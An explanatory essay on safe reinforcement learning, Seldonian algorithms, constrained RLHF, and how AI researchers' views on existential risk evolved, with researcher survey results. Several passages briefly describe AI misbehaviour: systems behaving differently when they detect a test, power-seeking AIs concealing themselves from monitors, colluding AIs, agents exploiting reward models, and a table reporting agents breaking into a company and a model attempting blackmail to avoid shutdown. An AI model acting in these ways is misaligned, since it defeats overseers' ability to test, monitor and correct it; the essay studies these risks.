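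Suppose a delivery robot can follow a fast policy, which earns 10 points a trip and causes 0.2 collisions on average, or a careful one, which earns 8 points and causes 0.05. If engineers set a limit of 0.1 collisions, only the careful policy meets it. Many training methods find that policy by maximising *J*ᵣ − λ(*J*c − *d*), where *J*ᵣ is the average points, *J*c is the average number of collisions, *d* is the limit, and λ is a penalty weight that training adjusts. When λ is 5, the fast policy scores 9.5 and the careful one 8.25, so the robot keeps driving fast. It is still over the limit, so training raises λ. When λ reaches 20, the fast policy scores 8 and the careful one 9, so the robot switches to the careful policy.

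The limit applies only to the average. An average of 0.1 could come from a scratch scored 0.1 on every trip, or an accident scored 100 on one trip in a thousand. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, notes that neither of two leading constrained methods guarantees safety on each run, and that estimation errors can push even the average over the limit. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning earned high rewards but broke the safety limits. Methods with an adjustable penalty kept to the limits more consistently than Constrained Policy Optimization, which has a stronger theoretical guarantee but relies on approximations in practice.

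### Safety in the objective and in exploration

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) covers any learning problem in which it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during training or use. García and Fernández worked at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid and submitted the survey in December 2013, a year before the San Juan conference. They divided the field into methods that change the agent's objective and methods that change how it explores.

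A cost limit changes the objective, and so does judging each policy by its worst outcome. In an example that García and Fernández took from an earlier researcher, one policy returns about 311 on average but can return as little as 44, while another always returns about 310. An agent that maximises the average return chooses the first policy and risks losing 266 points to gain one. But an agent that considers only the worst case gives full weight to disasters that may never happen, and one experimenter found that such extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

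Even with a better objective, an agent can come to harm while finding out which actions are dangerous. An agent that explores at random must enter a bad state before it can label that state as bad, and it cannot recover from some bad states, such as a helicopter crash. García and Fernández concluded that in high-risk settings no agent can avoid such states completely without outside knowledge. People can supply that knowledge through initial information, demonstrations, or advice from a teacher the agent can ask for help.

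They cared about safety for practical reasons, and wrote about expensive robots, bankrupt companies and injury to people or equipment. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández tested their method on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business. Their survey also covers a system that New York State used to improve its tax collection under legal and staffing constraints.

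### Algorithms that can return no solution

A limit is useful only if someone can tell which policies respect it, and the doctor or admissions officer who applies a learning algorithm usually cannot. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues gave that task to the algorithm's designer in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a 2019 paper in *Science*. Philip Thomas worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and his co-authors included Emma Brunskill of Stanford and Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They called their algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

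The user supplies a measure *g* of some unwanted behaviour, with values above zero meaning too much of it, and a tolerated failure probability δ. An algorithm *a* that learns from data *D* must then satisfy

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the data. If δ is 0.05 and many hospitals each run the algorithm on their own fresh data, at most about 5% of them will get an unacceptable policy, which is different from one policy harming 5% of patients.

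The algorithm works in four steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to find a candidate policy that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's unwanted behaviour.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The split is necessary because a search through thousands of policies will find some that look safe by luck. Data not used in the search provide a fair test.

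One way to calculate the bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of *n* independent trials is likely to be from the true average. If every cost lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true mean ≤ observed mean + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Suppose a policy has an observed mean cost of 0.05, the limit is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. With 1,000 trials, the added margin is about 0.039, so the upper bound is 0.089 and the policy passes. With 200 trials, the margin is about 0.087 and the bound is 0.137, so the algorithm returns no solution. The policy may be equally safe in both cases, but at this observed mean it needs at least 600 trials to pass.

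### What the experiments found

Thomas and colleagues first predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the team's website for general readers. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within 0.05 points with approximately 95% probability. The guarantee was approximate because the team used Student's t-test, which gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality but assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve.

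The team then predicted whether each student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Across 250 trials, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five, with little loss of accuracy. Two programs designed specifically for fairness each failed to meet at least one.

The reinforcement-learning test involved choosing how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The team compared a Seldonian algorithm with a standard one over 200 trials in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The user only had to recognise low blood sugar in the records and didn't need to know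 which settings of the insulin calculator caused it.

Thomas and colleagues traced this research to earlier algorithms from their own field, which guaranteed, with high probability, that a new policy would not earn less reward than the old one. Adobe, the NSF and an American education research agency funded them.

But they knew the long-term literature. They called AI's potential for harm, "including catastrophic harm", a pressing concern and cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for it. They also said their framework did not address unwanted behaviour "that the user never considered", and cited Amodei and Olah's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for that problem. The framework therefore did not cover Dietterich's unknown unknowns.

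The team's website says more pointedly that making machines behave well is "not a hypothetical problem to be dealt with in science fiction movies", or in the distant future, but a pressing one. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the *Science* paper, made the same contrast without mentioning films. Both present safety as a present-day problem of sexist predictions and bad prescriptions, without denying that a later catastrophe is possible. A reader who feared extinction could agree that those problems are urgent too. Stanford News (2019) reported that when the *Science* paper came out, Thomas acknowledged that the field was still far from guaranteeing Asimov's three laws of robotics, which begin with not injuring people.

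### Who took part in long-term safety events

Alan Fern, Dietterich's colleague at Oregon State, is the clearest link between this kind of work and MIRI. He spoke on the opening day of MIRI's 2016 colloquium and stayed for the weekend workshop on transparency. His work with Dietterich under the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grant included reinforcement learning. In the technical abstract FLI published, their team promised agents that would "act to minimize risk due to unknown unknowns". They planned to put safe outcomes before the goal, which is a form of constrained problem in which safety has absolute priority.

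MIRI's programme gives only the title of Fern's talk, *Toward Recognizing and Explaining Uncertainty*. Neither the programme nor FLI's account of the grant contains a statement from him about existential risk. The same is true of David Abel, a reinforcement-learning researcher from Brown University who attended the workshop on specifying preferences. Thomas, Brunskill, Barto, García and Fernández are not among the colloquium's speakers, the named participants in its workshops or the lead investigators of FLI's 2015 grants. These records cover only one summer and one grant programme, so the five may have taken part in other efforts.

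Tom Everitt of the Australian National University gave the colloquium's most explicit talk about dangerous reinforcement learners. He asked how to design goals for "arbitrarily intelligent agents" without giving them a reason for wireheading. He too proposed a constraint on the agent's actions, but he defined it through the agent's beliefs so that nobody would have to list the forbidden actions. A Seldonian algorithm needs a user who can recognise bad behaviour when it happens. That requirement is reasonable for controlling blood sugar but less so for an agent that might hide what it is doing.

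Another of FLI's 37 projects was close to safe reinforcement learning. Its investigators wanted planning and learning systems never to knowingly violate social norms, so that pursuing reward would not cause harmful side effects. They justified the work by the spread of such systems in robots, cars and games, and did not mention superintelligence.

### The same mathematics in "Concrete Problems"

"Safe exploration" was also one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and their co-authors. The paper referred readers to existing work on the subject, including the Madrid survey, and most of the remedies it discussed had already appeared in that work.

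| Remedy | In the survey by García and Fernández | In *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| Change the objective | Maximise the worst outcome, penalise variance or limit cost | Maximise the worst outcome or penalise variance |
| Learn from an expert | Derive a helicopter policy from a teacher's flights | Start from demonstrations, so that less exploration is necessary |
| Ask for help | Let the agent request a teacher's advice | Check risky actions with a person |
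| Keep a way back | Visit only states from which the agent can return | Take only actions from which a trusted policy could recover |

The Madrid researchers wanted to avoid wrecking a helicopter. Amodei and his colleagues wanted that too, but they were also thinking about much more capable systems. Despite their different motives, a student could take a method from either paper and write the same code.

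The last row of the table comes closest to the long-term worry. The survey describes work by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, who restricted an agent to policies that preserve its ability to return to earlier states, with a probability chosen by the user. The loss-of-control argument ends with a mistake that is irreversible in the same sense, because people get no second chance to correct it. Safe reinforcement learning thus had a precise definition of such a mistake before the two communities met. But to apply that definition, an agent needs a model of which actions are irreversible, and nobody has such a model for society as a whole.

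Statistical tests transfer less well, for two reasons. The first is that showing a disaster is rare takes an enormous sample. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure, which a company can collect for a website. The second is that nobody can run repeated trials of an event that would end civilisation.

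The other problem is that the bound, like the guarantee for Dietterich's anomaly detectors, holds only if the trials resemble later use. Unlike an insulin calculator, a more capable system might detect that it is in a trial and behave differently, which would make its cost in the trial a poor guide to its cost in use.

### Constraints on language models and agents

Developers now apply the constrained problem to language models, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harmfulness. Training maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

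Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added a Seldonian test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Thomas was one of the two senior authors, with Scott Niekum, also at Amherst. The team trained each model under a pessimistic version of the limit and then tested it on held-back prompts. In 30 trials with δ set at 0.1, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of 30 trials without a failure would have been about 4%. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It judged them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

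The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, which is not the same as harm. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on which of two answers was more harmful. Scores of 3 and 1 fit such a comparison as well as scores of 103 and 101, so the comparisons do not determine which score separates harmless answers from harmful ones. Yet their 30-trial experiment set the limit at zero. Safe RLHF's training included terms that pushed the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, but the newer method left these terms out. Chittepu and colleagues do acknowledge another weakness, that the guarantee assumes users will keep sending the same kinds of prompts. People who want harmful answers can rephrase their requests until one works.

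Other researchers have adapted constraints to GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found that the obvious adaptation, which adds the reward and the constraint penalties together before scaling them to the group, fails. Raising the penalty on one constraint also changes the weight of the reward and of every other constraint. Scaling each score separately avoids this. In tests on a simple grid world, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning, their method kept to the limits better without losing performance.

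Within months, others took up the method for uses that require no opinion about superintelligence. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a version of it to train robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour whenever the average amount of it in a batch of attempts exceeds the limit. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tests the method on language-model agents that choose clinical actions, and also blocks any action that the simulated clinic does not allow. The block applies at every step, unlike a limit on an average. *LACONIC* (2026) applies constrained reinforcement learning to the length of a model's answers, penalising extra text rather than unsafe behaviour.

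Chittepu and colleagues also gave no long-term reason for their work. They cited misinformation, toxic answers and help with dangerous activities, and stressed uses such as medical consultation and legal reasoning. But they did part of the research in an Amherst laboratory supported by the NSF, the Center for AI Safety and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks. Funders worried about extinction were still paying for research that researchers justified by nearer dangers, ten years after FLI's first grants.

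## Colleagues who did come to accept the long-term risk

Dan Hendrycks wrote papers with Dietterich in 2018 and 2019 on how image classifiers handle unfamiliar objects and damaged pictures. In 2022 he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which supported the Amherst laboratory. In May 2023 he organised the Center's statement on extinction, which Dietterich likened to a fundraising letter. Hendrycks predicted in a Time profile that year (*Dan Hendrycks*) that an international arms race in AI would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

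Hendrycks had probably accepted the long-term argument before he worked with Dietterich. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he recalled his first paper, from 2016, which introduced an activation function, the rule by which a unit in a neural network turns its input into an output. He wanted to finish one such paper "before I get into the safety stuff", to show that he could do ordinary machine learning research. He has also said that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* influenced his decision to work on safety. If he remembers both correctly, he knew the case for extinction risk about two years before his first paper with Dietterich.

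Readers of those papers would have seen little sign that Hendrycks accepted the long-term risk. In the introduction to their paper on outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about unrelated images, Hendrycks and colleagues justified detecting unfamiliar inputs with the examples of new astronomical phenomena, unknown diseases and failing sensors. Hendrycks later explained his general approach in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He would offer machine learning researchers interesting problems and try to make safety work prestigious, rather than try to persuade them with "alignment philosophy arguments". He wrote that a few "card-carrying x-risk researchers" could not produce all the small improvements that safe systems need, and that the field would not grow if its members sneered at people working on nearer dangers.

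So a researcher who accepted the risk of extinction could have good reason to leave it out of a paper. A paper's stated purpose is weak evidence of what its authors believe, at least when they write for sceptical colleagues.

### Robustness and monitoring inside an existential-risk argument

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divided safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and reducing hazards in deployment. In the abstract, they justified the work by pointing to the use of machine learning in high-stakes settings and to new problems with large models. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) kept almost the same division and built an argument about existential risk around it.

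They started from an equation in ordinary risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A driver can reduce the hazard of a crash by slowing down, exposure by choosing safer roads, and vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. Hendrycks and Mazeika assigned each kind of safety research to a part of the equation.

| Research | What it reduces | Possible use with advanced AI |
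|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | Stop one AI system from exploiting flaws in another that scores its behaviour |
| Monitoring | Exposure | Notice hidden abilities, new goals or deception early |
| Alignment | Hazard | Make systems less inclined to lie or seek power |
| Systemic safety | All three | Improve cyberdefence and the decisions of political leaders |

An engineer could use this scheme for a chemical plant. To extend it to extinction, Hendrycks and Mazeika divided the product by people's ability to cope with an accident. After losing control of a very capable AI system, people might have no ability to cope, which would make the risk infinite. But any permanent catastrophe, however unlikely, would get the same infinite score, so the equation could not help anyone choose between dangers.

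Their argument from "nines of reliability" is better. A system that avoids disaster with probability *p* has *k* nines, where

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

Reliability of 99% is called two nines, and 99.9% is three. Some number of nines is enough for most products, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that no number is enough when a single failure is permanent. If the risk of such a failure is 1% every year, civilisation lasts 100 years on average, and one more nine extends that to 1,000. A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and reply that the yearly risk is already tiny. The argument also assumes that disasters happen at random and at a steady rate, which fits a faulty valve better than a system that looks for gaps in its safeguards.

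Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire for researchers to assess how their work affects existential risk. They filled it in for five papers, including the one on outlier exposure, which they had written with Dietterich. He was not an author of the sheet, which kept the method but expanded its purpose to include detecting "colluding AIs" and suspicious activity by people seeking weapons of mass destruction. If the weapons were themselves power-seeking AI systems, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote, anomaly detection might be essential, "since they would likely be actively concealed".

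Concealment makes the task hard for these detectors. The guarantee that Dietterich and Hendrycks had helped to prove in 2018 did not cover adversaries, and learning to flag emojis does little to prepare a detector for a system that hides its behavior. Hendrycks and Mazeika recalled that Volkswagen had programmed engines to cut their emissions only during tests, and they wanted monitors that could withstand deliberate evasion. They also conceded that good detectors could help a totalitarian regime stay in power.

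In their robustness section, Hendrycks and Mazeika worried, like Goodfellow in 2017, that an agent would exploit errors in the learned model that scores it. They therefore wanted protection against powerful optimisers using unexpected attacks, which likewise requires more than good average performance on damaged images. They did not cite the benchmark Hendrycks and Dietterich had used to measure that performance.

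### Borrowing from reliability research without its premises

The questionnaire also contains much of Dietterich's advice about organisations. Its list of indirect influences on risk includes near misses, reluctance to simplify and several other points from the research on aircraft carriers and nuclear plants that he had used. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite LaPorte, one of the original researchers, but not Dietterich's paper, so they may have drawn directly on the older research.

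They also disagreed with Dietterich about relying on people. Their sheet treats dependence on people as a weakness in a safety method, on the principle that "any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable". Dietterich thought that no automated system could do without people, and he wanted organisations to make those people reliable.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger also drew on Dietterich's work through the meetings of 2016. Critch had organised the New York workshop with Dietterich, and Krueger had taken part in MIRI's colloquium. Their 2020 research agenda on existential safety cited Dietterich on high-reliability organisations. Dietterich did not accept their premise, and in 2023 he was still calling talk of existential threats a distraction.

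Hendrycks and Mazeika shared MIRI's fear of long-term risk but were critical of the abstract research it favoured. They wrote that such work treats safe AI "more like a mathematics puzzle" with zero risk as the answer, whereas everyone who runs a dangerous technology knows that some risk remains. Their method was closer to Dietterich's than to MIRI's, since they preferred to study small, measurable versions of future problems in current systems and make gradual progress on them.

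### Jacob Steinhardt

Steinhardt helped organise all three workshops on reliable machine learning, and later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. He was also one of Hendrycks's two doctoral advisers, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's biography, *Dr Dan Hendrycks*. The two men's views are therefore not independent evidence of how researchers came to accept the long-term risk.

Jacob Noah Steinhardt explained why he cares about "AI Existential Safety" in a Future of Life Institute profile from 2021 or later. He expected AI to transform society within decades, "potentially automating and then surpassing almost all human labor". He wanted better forecasts, better tools for understanding and aligning AI, and a community ready to act. He did not mention extinction. He listed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among his work relevant to existential safety. That 2016 paper, which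 he co-wrote with Amodei, Olah and others, had set extreme scenarios aside.

He was writing with Amodei in the same months as the first workshop. In January 2015, the LessWrong user jsteinhardt, presumably the same person, had defended Dietterich and Horvitz against a misleading quotation. He therefore already knew the long-term community and its arguments, and it would be wrong to count him as a sceptic whom the workshops converted. None of this shows how likely he thought a catastrophe was, then or later.

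Steinhardt has consistently connected present problems to future ones. In *Aligning Massive Models* (2023), a talk to other researchers, he said he was trying to link the failures already visible in today's models with those people fear from later models. That aim also fairly describes the 2016 paper.

### Krueger's memory of polite indifference

Krueger already feared extinction when he started his doctorate. He remembers that around 2016, after a polite exchange about his work, he would sometimes ask colleagues whether they worried that AI might kill everyone. They would say not really and return to their own research. He felt they were treating him like a cult member, changing the subject to avoid hearing about his strange beliefs.

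In his account, the main objection was that truly powerful AI was too far off. Andrew Ng, who had sat on AAAI's 2008–09 panel, compared the worry to a fear of overpopulation on Mars. Colleagues discounted Stuart Russell's warnings because they associated him with an older style of AI that machine learning had overtaken.

These memories come from one participant, Krueger, who wrote them down ten years later and now runs an organisation campaigning for an indefinite halt to AI development. They fit the polite silence that met Richard Mallah's talk in Pittsburgh in 2016. But researchers are politely uninterested in most topics outside their own, and Krueger says the researchers he describes gave his subject much the same respect as any other. Their reaction shows how little attention they paid to the risk, but we can't tell from it what they would have concluded if they had studied it.

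### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, who taught Krueger, at first dismissed worry about the long-term risk as nonsense. By Krueger's account, Bengio soon softened and thought it reasonable for a few people to work on the risk while everyone else dealt with more pressing problems. Bengio eventually studied it himself. His change of view is the clearest among the three colleagues, and he has explained it at length.

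In April 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin reminded Bengio that he had called such fears ridiculous in 2019. Bengio thought he had been referring to the Terminator story, but he did not defend his old attitude. He had known the argument about loss of control for more than a decade, and had read Russell's book on it that year. He said he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was so far off that people would enjoy AI's benefits long before it arrived. He was also working to make AI smarter, and wanted to feel good about his work.

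After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Bengio could no longer dismiss the risk as distant. He already knew that neural networks are hard to control, especially after reinforcement learning. He thought about his children's future and could not go on as before. He sought reassurance from people who expected things to turn out well, but their arguments did not convince him.

Bengio's love for his children explains why he began to look at the danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is real. For that, he cites the speed of progress and the difficulty of control. His account of his earlier self is not evidence either. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported that he told Fortune people do not allow thoughts that threaten their image of themselves. Sceptics can make a similar claim about worried researchers, that they have read too much science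 fiction. When Wiblin raised this difficulty, Bengio agreed that he had to answer the sceptics' arguments one by one.

By January 2026 Bengio was less gloomy. He told Goldman he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, but his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". The reason was his research at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 with money from the Gates Foundation, FLI and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

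LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Today's models first learn to continue a text as a person might, and then to give answers that people reward. Bengio believes the first stage can teach them human drives such as self-preservation, and that the second teaches them to please. Scientist AI would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would separate established facts, such as mathematical proofs, from reports of what people have said. If many people say the Earth is flat, the system should infer that they hold a false belief.

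Bengio would first use such a predictor to guard other AI systems by estimating the chance that an action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Dietterich's detectors measure only how unfamiliar something is, so a predictor of harm would add a missing safeguard if it worked. Bengio then wants to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a user's goal safely. He says he can prove that, if training meets certain conditions, the chance that the system will do harm because of hidden goals is vanishingly small. As of April, he had not published the mathematics.

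The guarantee would not cover people who misuse AI. Bengio had come to think that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than people losing control of AI. He said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable, though he did not claim that catastrophe was certain. One listener doubted that a system built around prediction could compete with agents trained directly to act. Another pointed out that an honest warning of failure would not stop a developer who feared that someone more reckless would get there first.

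Bengio's most urgent request was that companies not use untrusted AI to design its successors. In 2015, Dietterich had identified much the same process as the only way an intelligence explosion could happen, and had wanted strict limits on it.

### What separates those who changed

Bengio explains his own failure to see the danger by saying that scientists who build ever more capable AI have a motive to play it down. That does not explain why Dietterich remained doubtful. He had spent years on robustness, and a larger danger would have made that research look more important.

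Age does not explain the difference either. Hendrycks was 28 in 2023, but Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the most senior people in the field when ChatGPT alarmed them. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both, saw the same language models and did not become alarmed. Working in a university cannot be decisive, since Bengio and Dietterich were both professors. Money from people who feared extinction did not decide it either, since Dietterich accepted it too.

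A more promising explanation is that people had doubted the risk for different reasons, and that different events undermined those reasons.

| Researcher | Early reason for doubt | Later evidence that bears on it | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selman | His 2009 panel saw no urgency | Machines began to see and hear | Took the question more seriously by 2015 |
| Bengio | The danger was far off | ChatGPT | A leading voice on the risk from 2023 |
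| Dietterich | People could easily limit an AI system's resources | OpenAI's agents broke into another company in 2026 | Expects people to lose control of some agents, but has not endorsed the fear of extinction |
| LeCun | AI has no survival instinct | In tests, Claude attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown | Sees no catastrophic risk from today's systems |

Different doubts may explain why chatbots persuaded Bengio and rogue agents persuaded Dietterich. Bengio doubted only when the risk would arrive, so faster progress could change his mind, while Dietterich doubted the mechanism and may have needed to see it at work. LeCun fits this explanation less well. Models that resist shutdown in tests are evidence against his argument, though he could reply that a model trained on human writing is only imitating people, and that today's systems are too weak to matter.

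With so few cases, almost any explanation can seem to fit. Bengio and Hinton changed their minds, while LeCun and Dietterich mostly did not. If coin tosses decided which of the four had some trait, that trait would separate the two pairs perfectly one time in eight. Someone who tried four unrelated traits, such as age, contact with language models, earlier beliefs and type of employer, would have a 41% chance of finding at least one that separated them perfectly by luck.

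The four are also famous, which biases the sample. A prominent scientist who changes his mind is interviewed about it, but a professor who reads the same arguments and stays unconvinced usually has no occasion to say so.

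## How common the sceptical position was among AI researchers

Surveys can reach sceptical researchers who don't give interviews. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI since 2012, and their results seem to conflict. In one survey, half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or more. In another, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

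Both results can be right, because questionnaires often fail to separate three attitudes. A researcher may think safety research valuable, think an AI catastrophe possible, or organise her own work around preventing one. A high figure for one attitude is weak evidence for the others, since someone who designs brakes for self-driving cars may value safety research and still regard extinction as science fiction. Bostrom held all three attitudes, whereas in 2015 Dietterich valued safety research and conceded that people might lose control of AI, but spent his grant studying how classifiers handle unfamiliar objects.

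### Etzioni's question about dates

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would reach a high level of intelligence and what risks would follow. Bostrom cited such surveys in *Superintelligence*. Oren Etzioni, who had called worry about superintelligence a fringe argument, distrusted them and ran his own survey.

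AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for contributions usually made over at least ten years. The survey included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and had one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen.

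Etzioni classed 92.5% of the replies as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", his description of anything more than 25 years away. He published the results that September in an article whose headline said that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell answered that Etzioni had never asked his respondents about a threat. Russell, one of the best-known scientists warning of the danger, had himself chosen "more than 25 years" as the time until superintelligence. Bostrom also thought that it might well arrive later than the experts in his own surveys expected. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change, and that the same replies would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

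Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's question asked about timing, not risk. Etzioni replied that scientists should judge the risk by data and that his article had supplied some, but he did not explain how a date could measure danger. The figure Dafoe and Russell offered instead does not measure existential risk either. They reported that more than half of the leading researchers in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", but "on balance bad" might include mass unemployment.

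Etzioni's survey therefore measured none of the three attitudes. It did show how many senior researchers believed the danger was a long way off, the belief that had reassured Bengio.

### Three surveys by AI Impacts

The most cited figures come from AI Impacts, whose first survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, the same weeks as the meetings in Berkeley, New York and Pittsburgh. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 survey and compared it with one from 2022.

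| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | Half the authors at the same two | Authors at six leading AI venues |
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | About 17% | 15% |
| Median chance that AI better than people at every task has an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
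| Median chance that people's inability to control AI causes it | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 48% | Slightly under 70% | 70% |

A third version of the extinction question, new in 2023, asked about the next 100 years, and its median was also 5%.

The rows on extremely bad outcomes measure whether researchers think catastrophe is possible, and many do. The last row measures whether they value safety research, but the surveys defined this broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. Their examples included research on long-term existential risks, formal verification, and making algorithms easier to interpret "for the purpose of improving the safety and robustness of AI systems". Platzer and MIRI could therefore have given the same answer in asking for more safety research, even if he was thinking of his aircraft and they were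 thinking of superintelligence.

Another set of questions came closer to separating the attitudes. Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that a highly capable system will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2016, 70% called this at least a moderately important problem, but 63% said it was less valuable to work on now than other problems in the field, and about 8% said it was more valuable. The 2016 respondents also doubted the intelligence explosion about as much as Dietterich did. Half put the chance that the argument for it was broadly correct at 40% or less.

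AI Impacts took the results of its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* as confirmation that AI risk had become a mainstream concern among researchers. That fairly describes what researchers thought society should support, but not which problems they thought deserved their own field's time. By 2023, the share choosing one of the two strongest answers about the problem's importance had risen from 39% to 54%, but respondents still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

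### Whether the wording produced the worry

Dietterich complained that the survey assumes machines will one day outperform people at every task. This is true of the question about extremely bad outcomes but not of the three questions about extinction. The medians for those three were the same or higher, so the assumption cannot explain the result.

The wording did affect the answers in another way. Researchers asked about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about any catastrophe caused by AI gave 5%. The first is one kind of the second, so it cannot be more probable. Mentioning a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and her colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI as almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of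 rare events, such as death by lightning.

Grace, in *FAQ*, doubts that her respondents wrote 5% when they meant some tiny fraction, because anyone with a tiny number in mind would more naturally enter 0 or 1, and many people gave 10% or more. This is a good answer to the charge of careless rounding, but it does not show that respondents had a settled estimate before being asked. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. In the 2023 survey, for example, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities, but within 17 years when they were given probabilities and asked for years. She thinks the answers are still useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

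She also concedes that the questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some respondents wrote in disasters other than extinction, so a newspaper that reports a 5% chance of extinction may overstate what they meant.

Worried people might also have been more willing to answer. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. But about 85% of those invited never answered. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar outcome. Commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* in January 2024, Paul Christiano calculated that the true share would be about 20% if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond, but he found a bias that large implausible.

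A much smaller response bias would be enough to change the better-known claim about half the field. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If such people were 1.4 times as likely as others to reply, the true share would be just under half.

Grace's best evidence against this kind of bias comes from respondents who had thought about smarter-than-human machines only a little or hardly at all. They had no strong motive to take part, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. But the same evidence supports Dietterich's complaint that respondents were guessing, since people who have hardly thought about a subject can do little more than guess. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, perhaps because the arguments are good or perhaps because worried people think about it more.

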